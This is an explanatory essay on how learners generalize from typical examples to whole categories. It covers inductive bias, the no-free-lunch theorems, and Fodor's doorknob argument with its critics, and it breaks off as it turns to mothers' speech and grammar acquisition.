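# Learning General Concepts from Typical Examples, and Whether Built-in Preferences Explain It

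## The gap between a sample and a concept

Concept learning is the process by which a person, an animal or a machine uses a limited number of examples to learn how to sort things it has not met before. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists who study it all face the problem that the examples never determine where the category ends. Typical examples raise a curious version of this problem, because people mostly learn what a dog is from ordinary dogs, yet can then think about dogs in general, including odd ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed this out in 1998 and proposed that it is a law about minds like ours. Earlier experience might instead teach learners to generalize this way, or they might do so because of what they assume about where their examples came from.

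Suppose a child meets a golden retriever, a German shepherd and a collie, and hears an adult call each of them "dog". The general hypothesis is that a word, concept or rule covers the whole kind, so "dog" would apply to all dogs. The narrow hypothesis is that it covers only cases resembling those in the sample, so "dog" would apply only to dogs of roughly this build and not to a Pekinese. Many stranger hypotheses fit as well. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) lists some that are open to a child who has heard "dog" used of a single Dalmatian: all mammals, all dogs except Labradors, all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse, undetached dog parts, and things that are dogs if first seen before next Monday but cats if first seen later.

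Seeing three dogs of different breeds rules out a few candidates (the word can't mean "Dalmatian"), but every hypothesis in that list remains possible. More ordinary dogs would not help the child choose between the general hypothesis and the narrow one, because typical dogs fit both. The child could only tell them apart with an untypical animal, such as a Pekinese that an adult either calls "dog" or deliberately does not.

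### Concepts, stereotypes and typical members

A concept is a mental representation that someone uses to think about a kind of thing. By convention its name goes in capitals, as in DOG. *Categorization and Concepts* (Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, 2017) distinguishes the concept DOG from the category, which is the set of actual dogs. A concept's extension is the class of things it applies to, so the extension of DOG includes Pekinese, three-legged mongrels and dogs that never bark.

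A stereotype is the set of properties that members of a kind statistically tend to have, such as four legs, fur and barking for dogs. Psychologists usually call this a "prototype", though they don't generally mean one ideal dog. Gregory Murphy, in the chapter *Theories* of his 2002 book on concepts, describes a list of weighted features, in which short hair might have a high weight for dogs, long hair a lower one and hairlessness a very low one. On this account, a person adds up the weights of an animal's features, subtracts for features that don't belong, and counts the animal as a dog if the total passes some threshold. A German shepherd reaches the threshold quickly, while a sheepdog takes longer because its hair and shape are unusual.

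A typical exemplar is a member of a kind that has most of the properties in the kind's stereotype. The concept STEREOTYPIC DOG would apply only to typical dogs. If the weighted-list account is right, DOG and STEREOTYPIC DOG differ mainly in where the threshold lies. The puzzle would remain, because a sample of typical dogs fits a strict threshold as well as a lenient one.

Stereotypes may also fail to determine which things fall under a concept. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, use the example of grandmothers, who typically have grey hair, wrinkles and glasses. Mrs Doubtfire, the film character played by Robin Williams, fits this stereotype but is not a grandmother, and Tina Turner was a grandmother who didn't fit it. Similarly, Goldstone and colleagues note that people attribute many features of fish to dolphins but still classify them as mammals.

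Before the 1970s, most theories treated a concept as something like a definition that every member of the category satisfies equally. Eleanor Rosch led the challenge to this view. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied six everyday categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 members each. Other people had already rated how well each member fitted their idea of the category. Rosch and Mervis then asked 400 students to list the attributes of individual items. Each attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it, and an item's "family resemblance" was the sum of its attributes' scores. Items with higher totals were generally rated more typical, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

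Four of the six categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and the other two had none. Typical members had much more in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared 2. People think of the most typical members when they hear a category's name, and Rosch and Mervis thought this might explain why people feel certain that all the members have many things in common, even when they can't name one attribute that all of them share.

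The same fact makes the problem worse for someone learning from typical examples. The five most typical fruits share 16 attributes, but nearly all of these are missing from some other fruit. A learner who has seen only those five finds 16 apparent regularities, and the narrow hypothesis accounts for all of them.

Typicality also affects how people use a concept once they have it. Margolis and Laurence summarise the main findings: people are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, make fewer mistakes about typical members, and name typical members first when asked for examples. Typicality is also related to the order in which people learn words. It is different from how common something is. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives the example that a person may see both rugs and tables every day, but tables are much more typical furniture.

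Some categories also lack clear boundaries. In *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg had thirty college students make 540 judgements of category membership in each of two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends, and they often changed their minds between sessions. So the general hypothesis is itself vague in borderline cases. But the Pekinese, which Rosch and Mervis gave their raters as an example of a less "doggy" dog, is clearly a dog and not a borderline case.

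### Why examples alone are never enough

If several hypotheses fit the examples equally well, then whatever makes a learner choose one of them has to come from somewhere else. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980. The usual name for the missing ingredient is inductive bias: anything other than the data that makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another that fits equally well. ("Bias" here carries no suggestion of unfairness or error.)

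Mitchell's argument asks what would happen to a learner that had no such bias. This learner can represent every possible way of dividing objects into dogs and non-dogs, and it drops a hypothesis only when an example contradicts it. Four objects are enough to show the result. Let them be a retriever, a German shepherd, a Pekinese and a cat. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways of labelling them. Once the learner has heard that the retriever and the shepherd are dogs, four remain:

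| What "dog" would cover | Retriever | German shepherd | Pekinese | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs (general hypothesis) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Typical dogs (narrow hypothesis) | yes | yes | no | no |
| All four animals | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Typical dogs and cats | yes | yes | no | yes |

Two of the four labellings count the Pekinese as a dog and two do not, and the same is true of the cat. A learner that relies only on fit therefore has no basis for classifying either animal. A larger sample doesn't help it classify the objects that remain unlabelled. With *n* objects, *m* of them labelled, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the sample, and exactly half of those include any given unlabelled object in the concept. The learner can only repeat the labels it was given.

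The no-free-lunch theorems apply similar reasoning to a learner's rate of success. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert showed that for any two learning methods there are, loosely speaking, as many possible truths on which the first makes fewer errors about unseen cases as truths on which the second does. In the table, for example, a learner that always picks the general hypothesis is right about both remaining animals in one of the four possible worlds, about one of them in two worlds, and about neither in the last, so it averages one half. A learner that always picks the narrow hypothesis or tosses a coin also averages one half.

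The average comes out even only because all four worlds get the same weight, so it doesn't show that no way of learning is better than any other, though Wolpert did write in those terms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next case is still fifty-fifty however many examples a learner has seen. They see no reason to grant the assumption, but they keep a weaker result that needs no weighting. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. Every such method must therefore have an inductive bias, and how well it does depends on whether the bias suits the situation.

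Real situations seem to favour some biases over others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. By a standard bound they cite, at most about one in half a million random strings of bits has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets, by contrast, compress a great deal, so a learner that favours simple patterns has a good chance of doing well on many problems.

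It is less clear which concept a preference for simplicity would lead the child with the three dogs to learn. "Dog" looks simpler than "dog of ordinary build" only to someone who already has the concept DOG and can form the longer description from it. For a learner that starts from shapes, sizes and sounds, a tight cluster of similar animals might well be simpler to describe than dogs in general.

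### Limits and rankings

An inductive bias can operate in two quite different ways. It can limit the hypothesis space, meaning the set of all hypotheses that the learner is able to represent. Or it can leave the space wide and rank the hypotheses inside it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the limits "restriction biases" and the rankings "soft inductive biases", and illustrates the contrast with curve fitting. Someone who wants a smooth curve through some points could allow only straight lines and gentle bends. Alternatively, they could allow a polynomial with very high powers of *x*, and choose the weights *w*ⱼ on those powers so as to minimise

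misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ *w*ⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

The penalty grows with the power *j*. If the points lie on a line, many wild curves also pass through all of them, but the line is preferred because it has the lowest penalty. If the points follow a more complex curve, the fit can still use higher powers. Wilson argues that this is better than a hard limit because it excludes nothing that might be true. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate over language models and linguistics, makes the related claim that the soft constraints inside a large neural network's hypothesis space do more than its hard limits to determine the network's inductive biases.

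Research on word learning has relied on both kinds of bias. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss two well-known proposals for limits: that nouns refer to whole objects, and that they refer to categories in a hierarchy of kinds. Together these would exclude undetached dog parts and the Lone Ranger's horse, but not Dalmatians, dogs, mammals or animals. Another proposal is that children expect a new noun to name a mid-sized category, such as "dog". As a strict limit, this would let children learn "dog" but not "animal" or "Dalmatian". Xu and Tenenbaum instead rank hypotheses by probability.

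For adults, a limit on the hypothesis space is a poor explanation of why "dog" comes to mean DOG. People who rate dogs for dogginess are thinking about typical dogs as such, so they must be able to represent something close to STEREOTYPIC DOG, but they don't take the word to mean that. A very young child might not yet have the narrow concept, and in that case a limit could be part of the explanation.

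### Where a preference comes from

A built-in preference is an inductive bias that is present before the learner has any relevant experience. Such preferences are unusually clear in neural networks because researchers can examine a network before training. When Goldblum and colleagues gave number sequences to language models whose internal settings were still random, the models gave higher probability to continuations that kept the whole sequence simple.

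Other preferences come from earlier learning. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of bags of marbles. A statistical model is first given 20 bags, half of them all white and half all black. After a single black marble is drawn from a new bag, the model predicts that nearly the whole bag is black. If the 20 earlier bags were mixed, with about a quarter of the marbles black, the model still predicts more white than black after the same draw. People reasoned similarly in an experiment that Kemp and colleagues describe. Participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but estimated that a much smaller share was obese. Perhaps a child could similarly learn from "cup" and "shoe" that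 names tend to apply well beyond the first examples.

Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of explanation has to stop somewhere, because learning a preference also requires some prior expectation. Their model begins with a weak one, that bags tend to be uniform. They conclude that some constraints must be innate, and hope these are simple or general. If they are right, the disagreement over DOG is about how specific the innate part has to be. A mind could start with a preference for whole kinds over their typical members, or with something much broader that experience then narrows.

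The remaining possibility is a sampling assumption, which is what a learner assumes about how its examples were chosen. This assumption can change what a child concludes from the same examples and hypotheses. If the child assumes that adults pick clear cases when they teach a word, the absence of a Pekinese is no evidence about Pekineses. If the child assumes that the dogs are a random draw from everything people call "dog", a long run of ordinary ones begins to favour the narrow hypothesis, by what psychologists call the size principle.

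The source of a preference is hard to identify from the trained learner alone. Wilson gives an example from image recognition, where designers build convolutional networks so that shifting a picture shifts the network's response to match. Transformers, a more general type of network, don't have this rule built in, but after training they can follow it even more closely than convolutional networks do. A researcher who tested only the trained systems could easily misjudge which one started with the rule.

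An explanation of why a learner arrived at a general concept therefore has to answer four questions:

1. What was the sample? If it included a few Pekineses, the learner may have needed no special preference to reject the narrow hypothesis.
2. Which hypotheses fitted it? Only those that the learner could represent are relevant.
3. Which one did the learner take? Finding out requires a test on untypical cases, since the general and narrow hypotheses agree about all the others.
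4. Where did the preference come from? The best evidence comes from changing the learner's earlier experience, or its beliefs about how someone chose the examples, and seeing whether the preference changes too.

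## Doorknobs and Fodor's argument

Fodor's answer to the last of these questions was that the preference for general concepts is a feature of human minds. He reached it while trying to explain how anyone acquires a concept as ordinary as DOORKNOB. In *Innateness and Ontology, Part I*, the sixth chapter of his book *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (Oxford University Press, 1998), Fodor starts from two claims that he calls "informational atomism". The first is that a concept gets its content from a lawful connection between minds and the world. Roughly, DOG is about dogs because dogs reliably cause people to think DOG. The second is that most concepts for single words have no internal structure. BROWN COW has the parts BROWN and COW, but on this view COW has no parts, and neither does DOORKNOB. (Fodor concedes in a footnote that DOORKNOB looks like a compound of DOOR and KNOB,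 and asks readers to overlook this.) He says on page 121 that, as far as he can tell, nobody else thinks informational atomism has any chance of being true.

Philosophers call a concept with no parts "primitive". Fodor thought most concepts were primitive, because attempts to define them fail. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) go through his example of the verb "paint". Painting something can't just mean covering it with paint, because an exploding paint factory may cover bystanders without painting them. Adding that someone must do the covering on purpose doesn't help, because Michelangelo meant to cover the tip of his brush with paint when he dipped it, but he wasn't painting the brush. Fodor also denied that concepts have stereotypes as their parts, because stereotypes don't combine the way concepts do. A typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which is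 neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

### The Standard Argument

If DOORKNOB is primitive, it is hard to see how anyone could learn it. What Fodor calls the Standard Argument goes back to his work of 1975, and he restates it on pages 123 and 124:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what makes things fall under it, and to test them against experience.
2. This can work for a concept with a definition. If BACHELOR is UNMARRIED MALE, someone can learn it by finding out that things are bachelors because they are unmarried and male.
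3. If RED is primitive, the hypothesis to test would be that things fall under RED because they are red.
4. Nobody can form that hypothesis without already having RED.
5. So nobody learns a primitive concept by testing hypotheses. If there is no other way to learn a concept, people who have primitive concepts have them innately.

Combined with atomism, the argument applies to nearly every word in the dictionary. Laurence and Margolis note that a normal adult knows at least 60,000 words, which would mean at least 60,000 innate concepts, including MODEM and CARBURETOR. In a symposium transcript from Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), Fodor recalls that the usual response was "shock and outrage". The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared human brains for carburetors. Laurence and Margolis point out that this may be a good reason to reject the conclusion, but that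 it doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

By 1998 Fodor had proposed (pp. 124–126) that having a concept means being "locked" to a property, his term for the lawful connection between, say, DOORKNOB and the property of being a doorknob. If having a concept meant knowing something, such as a definition, it would be natural to think of learning it as hypothesis testing. On his account, someone could be locked to that property without holding any particular belief about doorknobs, so they might also become locked to it without testing a hypothesis. DOORKNOB could then be primitive and still not innate. Fodor doesn't think the older idea that concepts are skills would have achieved this, because the relevant skills depend on beliefs. For example, a person who identifies a dog by its barking has to believe that dogs bark.

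### Why doorknobs and not giraffes

Hypothesis testing explains why people usually get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs, and hardly ever from whipped cream or giraffes. Learners who are gathering evidence about what doorknobs are would be expected to get it from doorknobs. Giving up hypothesis testing loses this explanation, because if acquiring a concept is a bare causal process, any experience could in principle produce any concept. Fodor calls this the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem (p. 127).

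Stainton and Viger (2000), in a review of the book, compare concepts with antibodies. A person can acquire an antibody through exposure to the matching bacterium, but also from breast milk or an injection. Nobody acquires a concept such as CARBURETOR from milk or an injection, so the connection between concepts and the experiences that produce them is evidently much tighter than we would expect if it were merely causal.

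Fodor considers whether natural selection could have produced this connection, since an animal that got its concepts from the wrong things might not live long. He gives two replies on page 129. The first is that experience can only trigger a concept that is already present, so the concept would still be innate. The second is that natural selection has to work through some mechanism in the animal's head, and the obvious mechanism for getting DOORKNOB from doorknobs is inductive learning.

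This leaves him with a contradiction. The Standard Argument shows that people can't learn primitive concepts by induction, while the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem seems to show that they must. Rejecting atomism wouldn't remove the contradiction, because any theory that builds concepts out of other concepts must start from some primitive ones. Even RED, which nearly everyone would call primitive, follows the same pattern, since people get it from seeing things as red and not from seeing them as green or square.

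### What makes something a doorknob

Fodor's solution is that the connection follows from what doorknobs are. He argues for this by elimination, on pages 134 to 136. If being a doorknob meant satisfying a definition, philosophers and linguists should have found it by now. Doorknobs also don't have a hidden nature for science to discover, the way water did before chemists found out that it was H₂O. And unlike a particle's charge, being a doorknob isn't a basic fact about the universe, since a thing is a doorknob only because of its other properties. The only other possibility Fodor can think of is that doorknobs have in common how they strike us.

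Fodor thinks red works the same way. Red things all look red to people with normal sight, though they share no definition or hidden nature. Similarly, a doorknob is anything with the property that minds like ours lock to as a result of experience with typical doorknobs (page 137). If this is right, it is no coincidence that people get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of evidence. He adds that the locking has to happen because of the features that make the doorknobs typical. Otherwise, someone who looked at a few doorknobs that belonged to Jones might lock to the property of belonging to Jones.

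Fodor calls such properties "mind-dependent", but he insists that doorknobs are real. In the next chapter he says that fingers depend on hands, and there are certainly fingers. He exempts mathematical concepts from this account, along with concepts of natural kinds such as water, since a liquid could strike everyone as water and still be something else. But he seems to treat dogs like doorknobs. In a footnote on page 136, he discusses the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's view that there isn't really any such property as being a dog, and replies that there is one but it is mind-dependent. So the theory ought to cover the child with the three dogs.

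Much of the argument depends on the comparison with red. Keil and Wilson (2000), in *The Concept Concept*, doubt that even RED is primitive, since a creature that couldn't think about other colours, or didn't know that red was a colour, arguably wouldn't have the concept. They also point out that someone could acquire RED without ever meeting a red object, from a bright light shining on closed eyelids. Fodor can answer the second point, because he says that RED is caused by experiencing things as red, and the light might provide that experience. The first is harder to answer, because if RED requires COLOUR, even the best example of a stand-alone concept depends on another concept.

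### The general concept and the stereotype

Fodor admits on page 136 that his solution doesn't explain why experience of several typical doorknobs locks people to the property that doorknobs share, and not to some other property. He says the explanation must lie in "our kinds of minds". Two pages later he comes to the puzzle about typical examples.

People mostly learn what a doorknob is from good examples. But a typical doorknob is a better example of the doorknob stereotype than of a doorknob. It has nearly every feature in the stereotype, but it is no more a doorknob than a glass one shaped like a fox's head. The only exception Fodor allows is a kind whose members are all typical, in which case they are equally good examples of the kind and its stereotype. We would therefore expect people who learn from typical doorknobs to acquire the concept STEREOTYPIC DOORKNOB, but they acquire DOORKNOB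 instead.

The puzzle requires only that typical doorknobs, like the child's three dogs, fit both hypotheses. It doesn't need the stronger claim that they are *better* examples of the stereotype, which Bayesian theories of word learning make precise. A learner might have good reasons to infer something other than the property a sample illustrates best. Fodor makes the same point about children, who hear mostly short, simple sentences from their mothers but learn English, not just simple English. He concludes on page 139 that it must be a law that our kinds of minds go from mainly typical samples to the general concept.

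Fodor insists that this law is contingent, meaning it could have been otherwise. As with grandmothers, something can be a doorknob without fitting the stereotype, or fit the stereotype without being a doorknob. The class of doorknobs therefore can't be deduced from a list of the features, and a creature with the same eyes and the same examples might have counted only the typical ones as doorknobs. Fodor writes on page 140 that if human minds are in effect functions from stereotypes to concepts, that is "a very deep fact about us". A function here is a rule that gives one output for each input. He assumes that someone who knew enough about the brain could predict from the doorknob stereotype which possible objects people would count as doorknobs.

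Fodor also holds that, necessarily, doorknobs are what minds like ours generalize to, which seems to conflict with calling the law contingent. He avoids the conflict by using "minds like ours" to refer to human minds as they actually are. Creatures that generalized more narrowly could live among the same doorknobs and lack our concept.

However, the theory has the odd consequence that if doorknobs are whatever human minds generalize to, humans as a group can't have generalized wrongly. If our minds had generalized only to round brass knobs, a word we learned from round brass knobs would have applied only to those, and we wouldn't have wrongly left anything out. Psychology still has to explain how far people generalize. After seeing several similar objects, they acquire a concept that also covers objects without many of the features they saw.

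### Is this a preference among hypotheses?

If people lock to doorknobs without considering any hypotheses, it isn't obvious that they have an inductive bias. Fodor's comparison with colour suggests that they don't. To acquire RED, people need to be born with a working visual system, which isn't an idea or a belief. To acquire DOORKNOB, they would similarly need whatever mechanisms make doorknobs strike them as they do. Fodor ends the chapter by suggesting that there may be no innate ideas. But he still expects a lot of innate machinery, some of it specific to humans or to particular subjects, so his position is far from the view that people acquire concepts through general-purpose learning alone.

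Fodor's wording doesn't always match this picture. Stainton and Viger notice that he speaks of minds making "inductions" (p. 139) and of what they "generalize" to (p. 140), and they take this as a sign that his new account is still inductive. In the case of doorknobs, he could be speaking loosely. A device that responds to many kinds of doorknob after exposure to a few has generalized, in a sense, even if it never represented the alternatives.

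The loose reading works less well for grammar. On page 125 Fodor sides with linguists who think that learning a first language involves learning *that* it has a certain grammar. When he discusses mothers' speech, he asks why the child doesn't come to believe that English has a much simpler grammar than it does. The child here adopts one of two rival hypotheses. So the law seems to cover two quite different processes, only one of which involves choosing between hypotheses. It relates the learner's input to what is learned, but doesn't specify the process that connects them.

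The two possibilities make different predictions. Two people might see the same ten ordinary doorknobs, but one is told that a shopkeeper chose them for display because they were the most ordinary, and the other is told that they came at random from a warehouse. If learners are weighing hypotheses, this information should affect how widely they generalize. A mechanism like the one that makes tomatoes look red should give the same result in both cases, just as tomatoes look red however the greengrocer chose them.

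Fodor's discussion of the philosopher W.V.O. Quine, on pages 144 and 145, is also relevant to how people generalize. Quine held that people learn DOORKNOB by learning to respond to things similar to doorknobs. Fodor replies that this is empty if "similar" means similar in being a doorknob, and that people couldn't have an innate concept SIMILAR TO A DOORKNOB without also having DOORKNOB. The similarity therefore has to be explained through other properties, which Quine thought were sensory. Fodor uses the properties in the doorknob stereotype, which he can list without mentioning doorknobs. They include functions as well as shapes and colours.

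This avoids the circle, but it doesn't explain why people go beyond typical cases. Typical doorknobs are the most similar to the stereotype, less typical ones are less similar, and doorbells and drawer handles are somewhat similar too. Similarity ranks all these objects but doesn't determine which are doorknobs, so Fodor still needs something that sets a fairly generous limit.

### Why not let the stereotype be the concept?

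Fodor himself says on page 138 that concepts ought to be stereotypes. People who have a concept nearly always have its stereotype, and the best explanation of this close match would be that they are the same thing. He rejects this conclusion only because he thinks stereotypes don't combine properly. Hampton (2000), in *Concepts and Prototypes*, thinks Fodor should have accepted it.

Hampton asks where Fodor's stereotypes are. If they are in people's minds, then people represent doorknobs before they acquire the concept DOORKNOB, and it is hard to see why they would need to represent them twice. If they are out in the world, the world must contain one stereotype for KITSCH and another for GRUMPINESS, which seems absurd. Hampton proposes instead that people are connected to doorknobs by having a prototype of them, along with familiar examples and background beliefs. On this view, there is no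 further, structureless concept to acquire.

Hampton also studied how people combine categories. Most people deny that chess is a sport, but will agree that it is "a sport that is a game". Few people call a mushroom a vegetable and none call it a fruit, yet a large majority call it a "fruit or vegetable". These answers break the rules of logic, which suggests that people often judge combined categories by something like similarity. People also say that pet birds live in cages and talk, though they don't say this of pets or birds in general. Hampton thinks they picture actual pet birds and add what they know about them. This is a reasonable defence of prototypes as the material of everyday thinking, but it also gives Fodor some support, because the combination depends on knowledge that isn't in either prototype.

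If Hampton is right, the puzzle looks less mysterious, because it is about where people set the threshold on a list of features. He needs to explain only why they set it low, which they could perhaps have learned to do from earlier words, whereas Fodor needed a leap from one kind of mental representation to another.

### Stereotypes as a stage on the way

In 2008 Fodor published a sequel to his first book on the subject, *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited*, which gave stereotypes a definite place in the mind. The idea was already in circulation. Stainton and Viger had tried four ways of filling in the 1998 account and found that each broke one of Fodor's own conditions:

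- If a single red object is enough to switch on RED, the concept was innate all along.
- If people must apply DOORKNOB to several doorknobs before they lock, they need the concept before they have it.
- If a meaningless brain structure gradually gets its meaning by responding to doorknobs, it needs a place in a wider system of representations before it can be part of a thought, and atomism fails.
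- If people learn the stereotype first, and their minds then move automatically to the concept, it is unclear what makes the second step lead to DOORKNOB and not to SUSHI.

A note says that Fodor had suggested the last version to them himself.

It became Fodor's official account in *LOT 2*, and Margolis and Laurence (2011) quote its main statements in *Learning Matters*. People learn stereotypes, which are statistical summaries of experience. A brain process then takes them from the stereotype to the concept. Fodor calls this step "subintentional and subcomputational", meaning that it doesn't involve beliefs, evidence or the manipulation of symbols. It is just something that brains like ours do. This account makes it clearer why doorknobs produce DOORKNOB, since people need experience of doorknobs to learn the doorknob stereotype. It also makes the whole theory depend on the step from the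 stereotype to the general concept.

Stainton and Viger press their objection by asking what the representation of the stereotype contains. If it includes DOORKNOB, people must already have DOORKNOB to learn it. If it has no parts, nothing connects it with doorknobs in particular. But the representation could have parts such as ROUND, METAL and TURNS without including DOORKNOB, as Fodor's reply to Quine requires. That would explain why people acquire a concept of something like doorknobs rather than sushi, but not why the concept also covers atypical doorknobs.

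Margolis and Laurence find a different inconsistency. In *LOT 2* Fodor extended the Standard Argument to every concept, including complex ones such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, arguing that no one can test a hypothesis about green or triangular things without already thinking of them as green or triangular. By the same reasoning, no one could learn a stereotype by testing hypotheses about it. If people learn stereotypes in some other way, they might learn concepts the same way. This objection seems decisive against the combination of views in *LOT 2*. It is weaker against the 1998 argument, which concerned only primitive concepts and allowed that people could learn complex ones.

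They also doubt that a stereotype determines a concept. The best examples of the basic colours are much the same from culture to culture, but the boundaries differ between languages, and children learn the boundaries of their own community. If the brain turned each stereotype into a concept by a fixed process, children everywhere should have the same colour concepts. Similarly, many people have practically the same stereotype for gerbils as for hamsters but still acquire both concepts, whereas a fixed process would produce only one concept from one stereotype.

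Fodor could reply that a colour stereotype includes more than its best example. It might also include how common various shades are, and children who grow up with different languages hear colour words applied to different ranges of shades. But then the children have already learned something about the boundary from the sample, so they haven't reached the general concept from typical examples alone. The gerbils are harder for him to explain. People presumably keep the two concepts distinct because they hear two words and assume that there are two kinds of animal, and *LOT 2* excludes this sort of ordinary reasoning from the final step.

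### Accounts of the missing step

Laurence and Margolis propose a way someone could learn a primitive concept that is compatible with Fodor's own theory of content. If having the concept DOG means that dogs reliably cause one to think DOG, something in the mind must maintain this connection. They call it a sustaining mechanism. A child who sees a new animal creates a new mental symbol and stores information about the animal's shape, movements and sounds. The child also assumes that animals of one kind share some underlying nature that explains how they look and behave, an assumption psychologists call essentialism. Together, the stored information and the assumption determine when the child uses the symbol, so that it comes to track dogs.

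The account applies to the choice between DOG and STEREOTYPIC DOG. A child who treats typical features as signs of something deeper has a reason to accept a dog that lacks them and to reject a realistic toy that has them. Laurence and Margolis report that the psychologists Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine removing the insides or the outsides of various things. The children were more likely to think a dog would stop being a dog if it lost its blood and bones than if it lost its fur. They thought neither change mattered much for containers such as jars. Between 65% and 93% of their answers matched what adults would say, depending on the type of question.

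Essentialism can't be the whole explanation, though. The retriever, the shepherd and the collie share an underlying nature, but they also share one with all mammals, so the child can't work out how far to generalize from this assumption alone. The assumption doesn't obviously help with doorknobs either, because if Fodor is right, they have no hidden nature, and the children's answers about jars suggest children don't expect one in simple artefacts. Margolis and Laurence believe similar accounts are possible for other types of concept, but their detailed example is about natural kinds.

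Keil and Wilson help to fill this gap by observing that adults and children are convinced that being black has nothing to do with being a tyre, even though almost every tyre they see is black. Having four legs, however, seems central to being a dog, even to someone who has met a three-legged one. Keil and Wilson suggest that people judge features by their causal role rather than their frequency. A tyre works the same whatever its colour, but it would be of little use if it were square.

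This matters for Fodor's puzzle because blackness is about as strong a regularity as a sample could contain. A learner who relied on statistics would consider BLACK TYRE a strong candidate for the concept. People dismiss it at once, apparently because they know roughly what tyres are for. Someone who knows what a doorknob does could set aside brass and roundness for the same reason. On this account, people reach the general concept by reasoning about causes, without a special law that takes them from stereotypes to concepts. The account works best where the learner understands something about causes, and it is less clear how much a one-year-old understands about doorknobs.

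Another of their examples suggests that children don't always skip the narrow or superficial concept. Some young children take "uncle" to mean a certain kind of friendly man, which is close to treating the stereotype as the meaning. Later they realise that an uncle is a parent's brother, and at almost the same time they work out "aunt" and other kinship words. A child who had just understood how families are organised would probably revise all these words at once. If each stereotype led to its concept by a separate process, there would be no obvious reason for the changes to coincide. The example shows that a child can have the stereotype for some time before getting the concept, but it doesn't refute Fodor, who only claims that people *typically* acquire the general concept.

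Other critics question whether concepts must be acquired through either rational hypothesis testing or brute causation, the choice that led Fodor to his law. Fodor liked to illustrate brute causation with concepts acquired from surgery or a blow to the head. Margolis and Laurence reply that a great deal of learning is neither. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time forms the concept BLACK SWAN without testing a hypothesis, but the experience and the concept are clearly connected in content, and perception has the function of producing such results. Antony (2020), in *Not Rational, But Not Brutely Causal Either*, argues for a third category of "intelligible-causal processes" and uses it to answer the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem.

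A third category would make Fodor's theory about the nature of doorknobs unnecessary for its original purpose. If the process that produces a concept is sensitive to what the experience is of, we should expect doorknobs to produce DOORKNOB more readily than giraffes do. But DOORKNOB and STEREOTYPIC DOORKNOB are both intelligible results of looking at typical doorknobs. The same is true if learning is instead hypothesis testing, since the examples are evidence for both hypotheses. Solving the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem therefore doesn't explain why people generalize beyond typical cases.

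### Does a law of mind explain anything?

Fodor's critics dismiss his own explanation. Keil and Wilson accuse him of "licentiousness about psychological laws" and doubt that there is any independent account of what locking is. Laurence and Margolis say that his appeal to unknown brain mechanisms does nothing to explain why minds acquire the concepts they do. Fodor partly agrees, saying in a footnote on page 138 that a serious psychology of development would have to specify how much experience people need and under what conditions, and that no such psychology exists.

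A law can explain a particular case even if no one knows why the law holds. Suppose someone asks why this child has DOG and not STEREOTYPIC DOG. The answer that children generally acquire DOG, and that nothing unusual happened to this one, is somewhat informative. It is much less informative if the question is why children generally acquire DOG, because it only restates that they do. To go further, Fodor would have to describe the function from stereotypes to concepts well enough for someone to predict a new concept's boundary from its stereotype. He is confident that such predictions are possible in principle, but he doesn't make any.

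The law also leaves open where the preference comes from. Fodor describes minds as "set up" to generalize in this way, and he expects the mechanisms to be innate. But adults who take a new word to cover a whole kind also have "minds like ours", and they have already learned thousands of words that cover whole kinds. Separating the two explanations would require learners with a different history. A child might grow up with a language in which every noun covered only the typical members of a kind, and then hear a new noun used of three ordinary examples of something unfamiliar. The child should still expect the noun to cover the whole kind if the preference is innate and experience does little to change it, but should expect it to cover only the typical cases if people learn the preference from the words they already know.

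## Mothers' speech and the grammar children learn

Fodor's own example of the law is from grammar. Psycholinguists call the way mothers talk to small children "Motherese". Fodor says that mothers go out of their way to use stereotypic sentences (p. 139), which in English are fairly short and have a noun, a verb and another noun, such as "The dog chased the ball". So children hear a good sample of typical English sentences. The narrow hypothesis would be a rule that Fodor writes as S → NVN, meaning that every sentence consists of a noun, a verb and a noun, or some fairly simple elaboration of this. But children learn the general hypothesis, which is the whole grammar of English.

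Fodor gives two reasons why hearing sentences that break the narrow rule wouldn't be enough to make children give it up. Mothers shield their children from untypical sentences, and people say so many ungrammatical things that a child will hear exceptions to any grammar, including the right one. A child who had adopted the narrow rule could dismiss "Where did the ball go?" as a mistake, just as a child with the right grammar has to dismiss real mistakes. If no single exception refutes a grammar, something else must steer children away from the narrow rule, and Fodor thinks it is a law about our kinds of minds.

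This argument assumes that mothers mostly use noun-verb-noun sentences and that mistakes are common enough to hide the real counterexamples. Recordings of mothers' speech cast doubt on both assumptions.

### What mothers say

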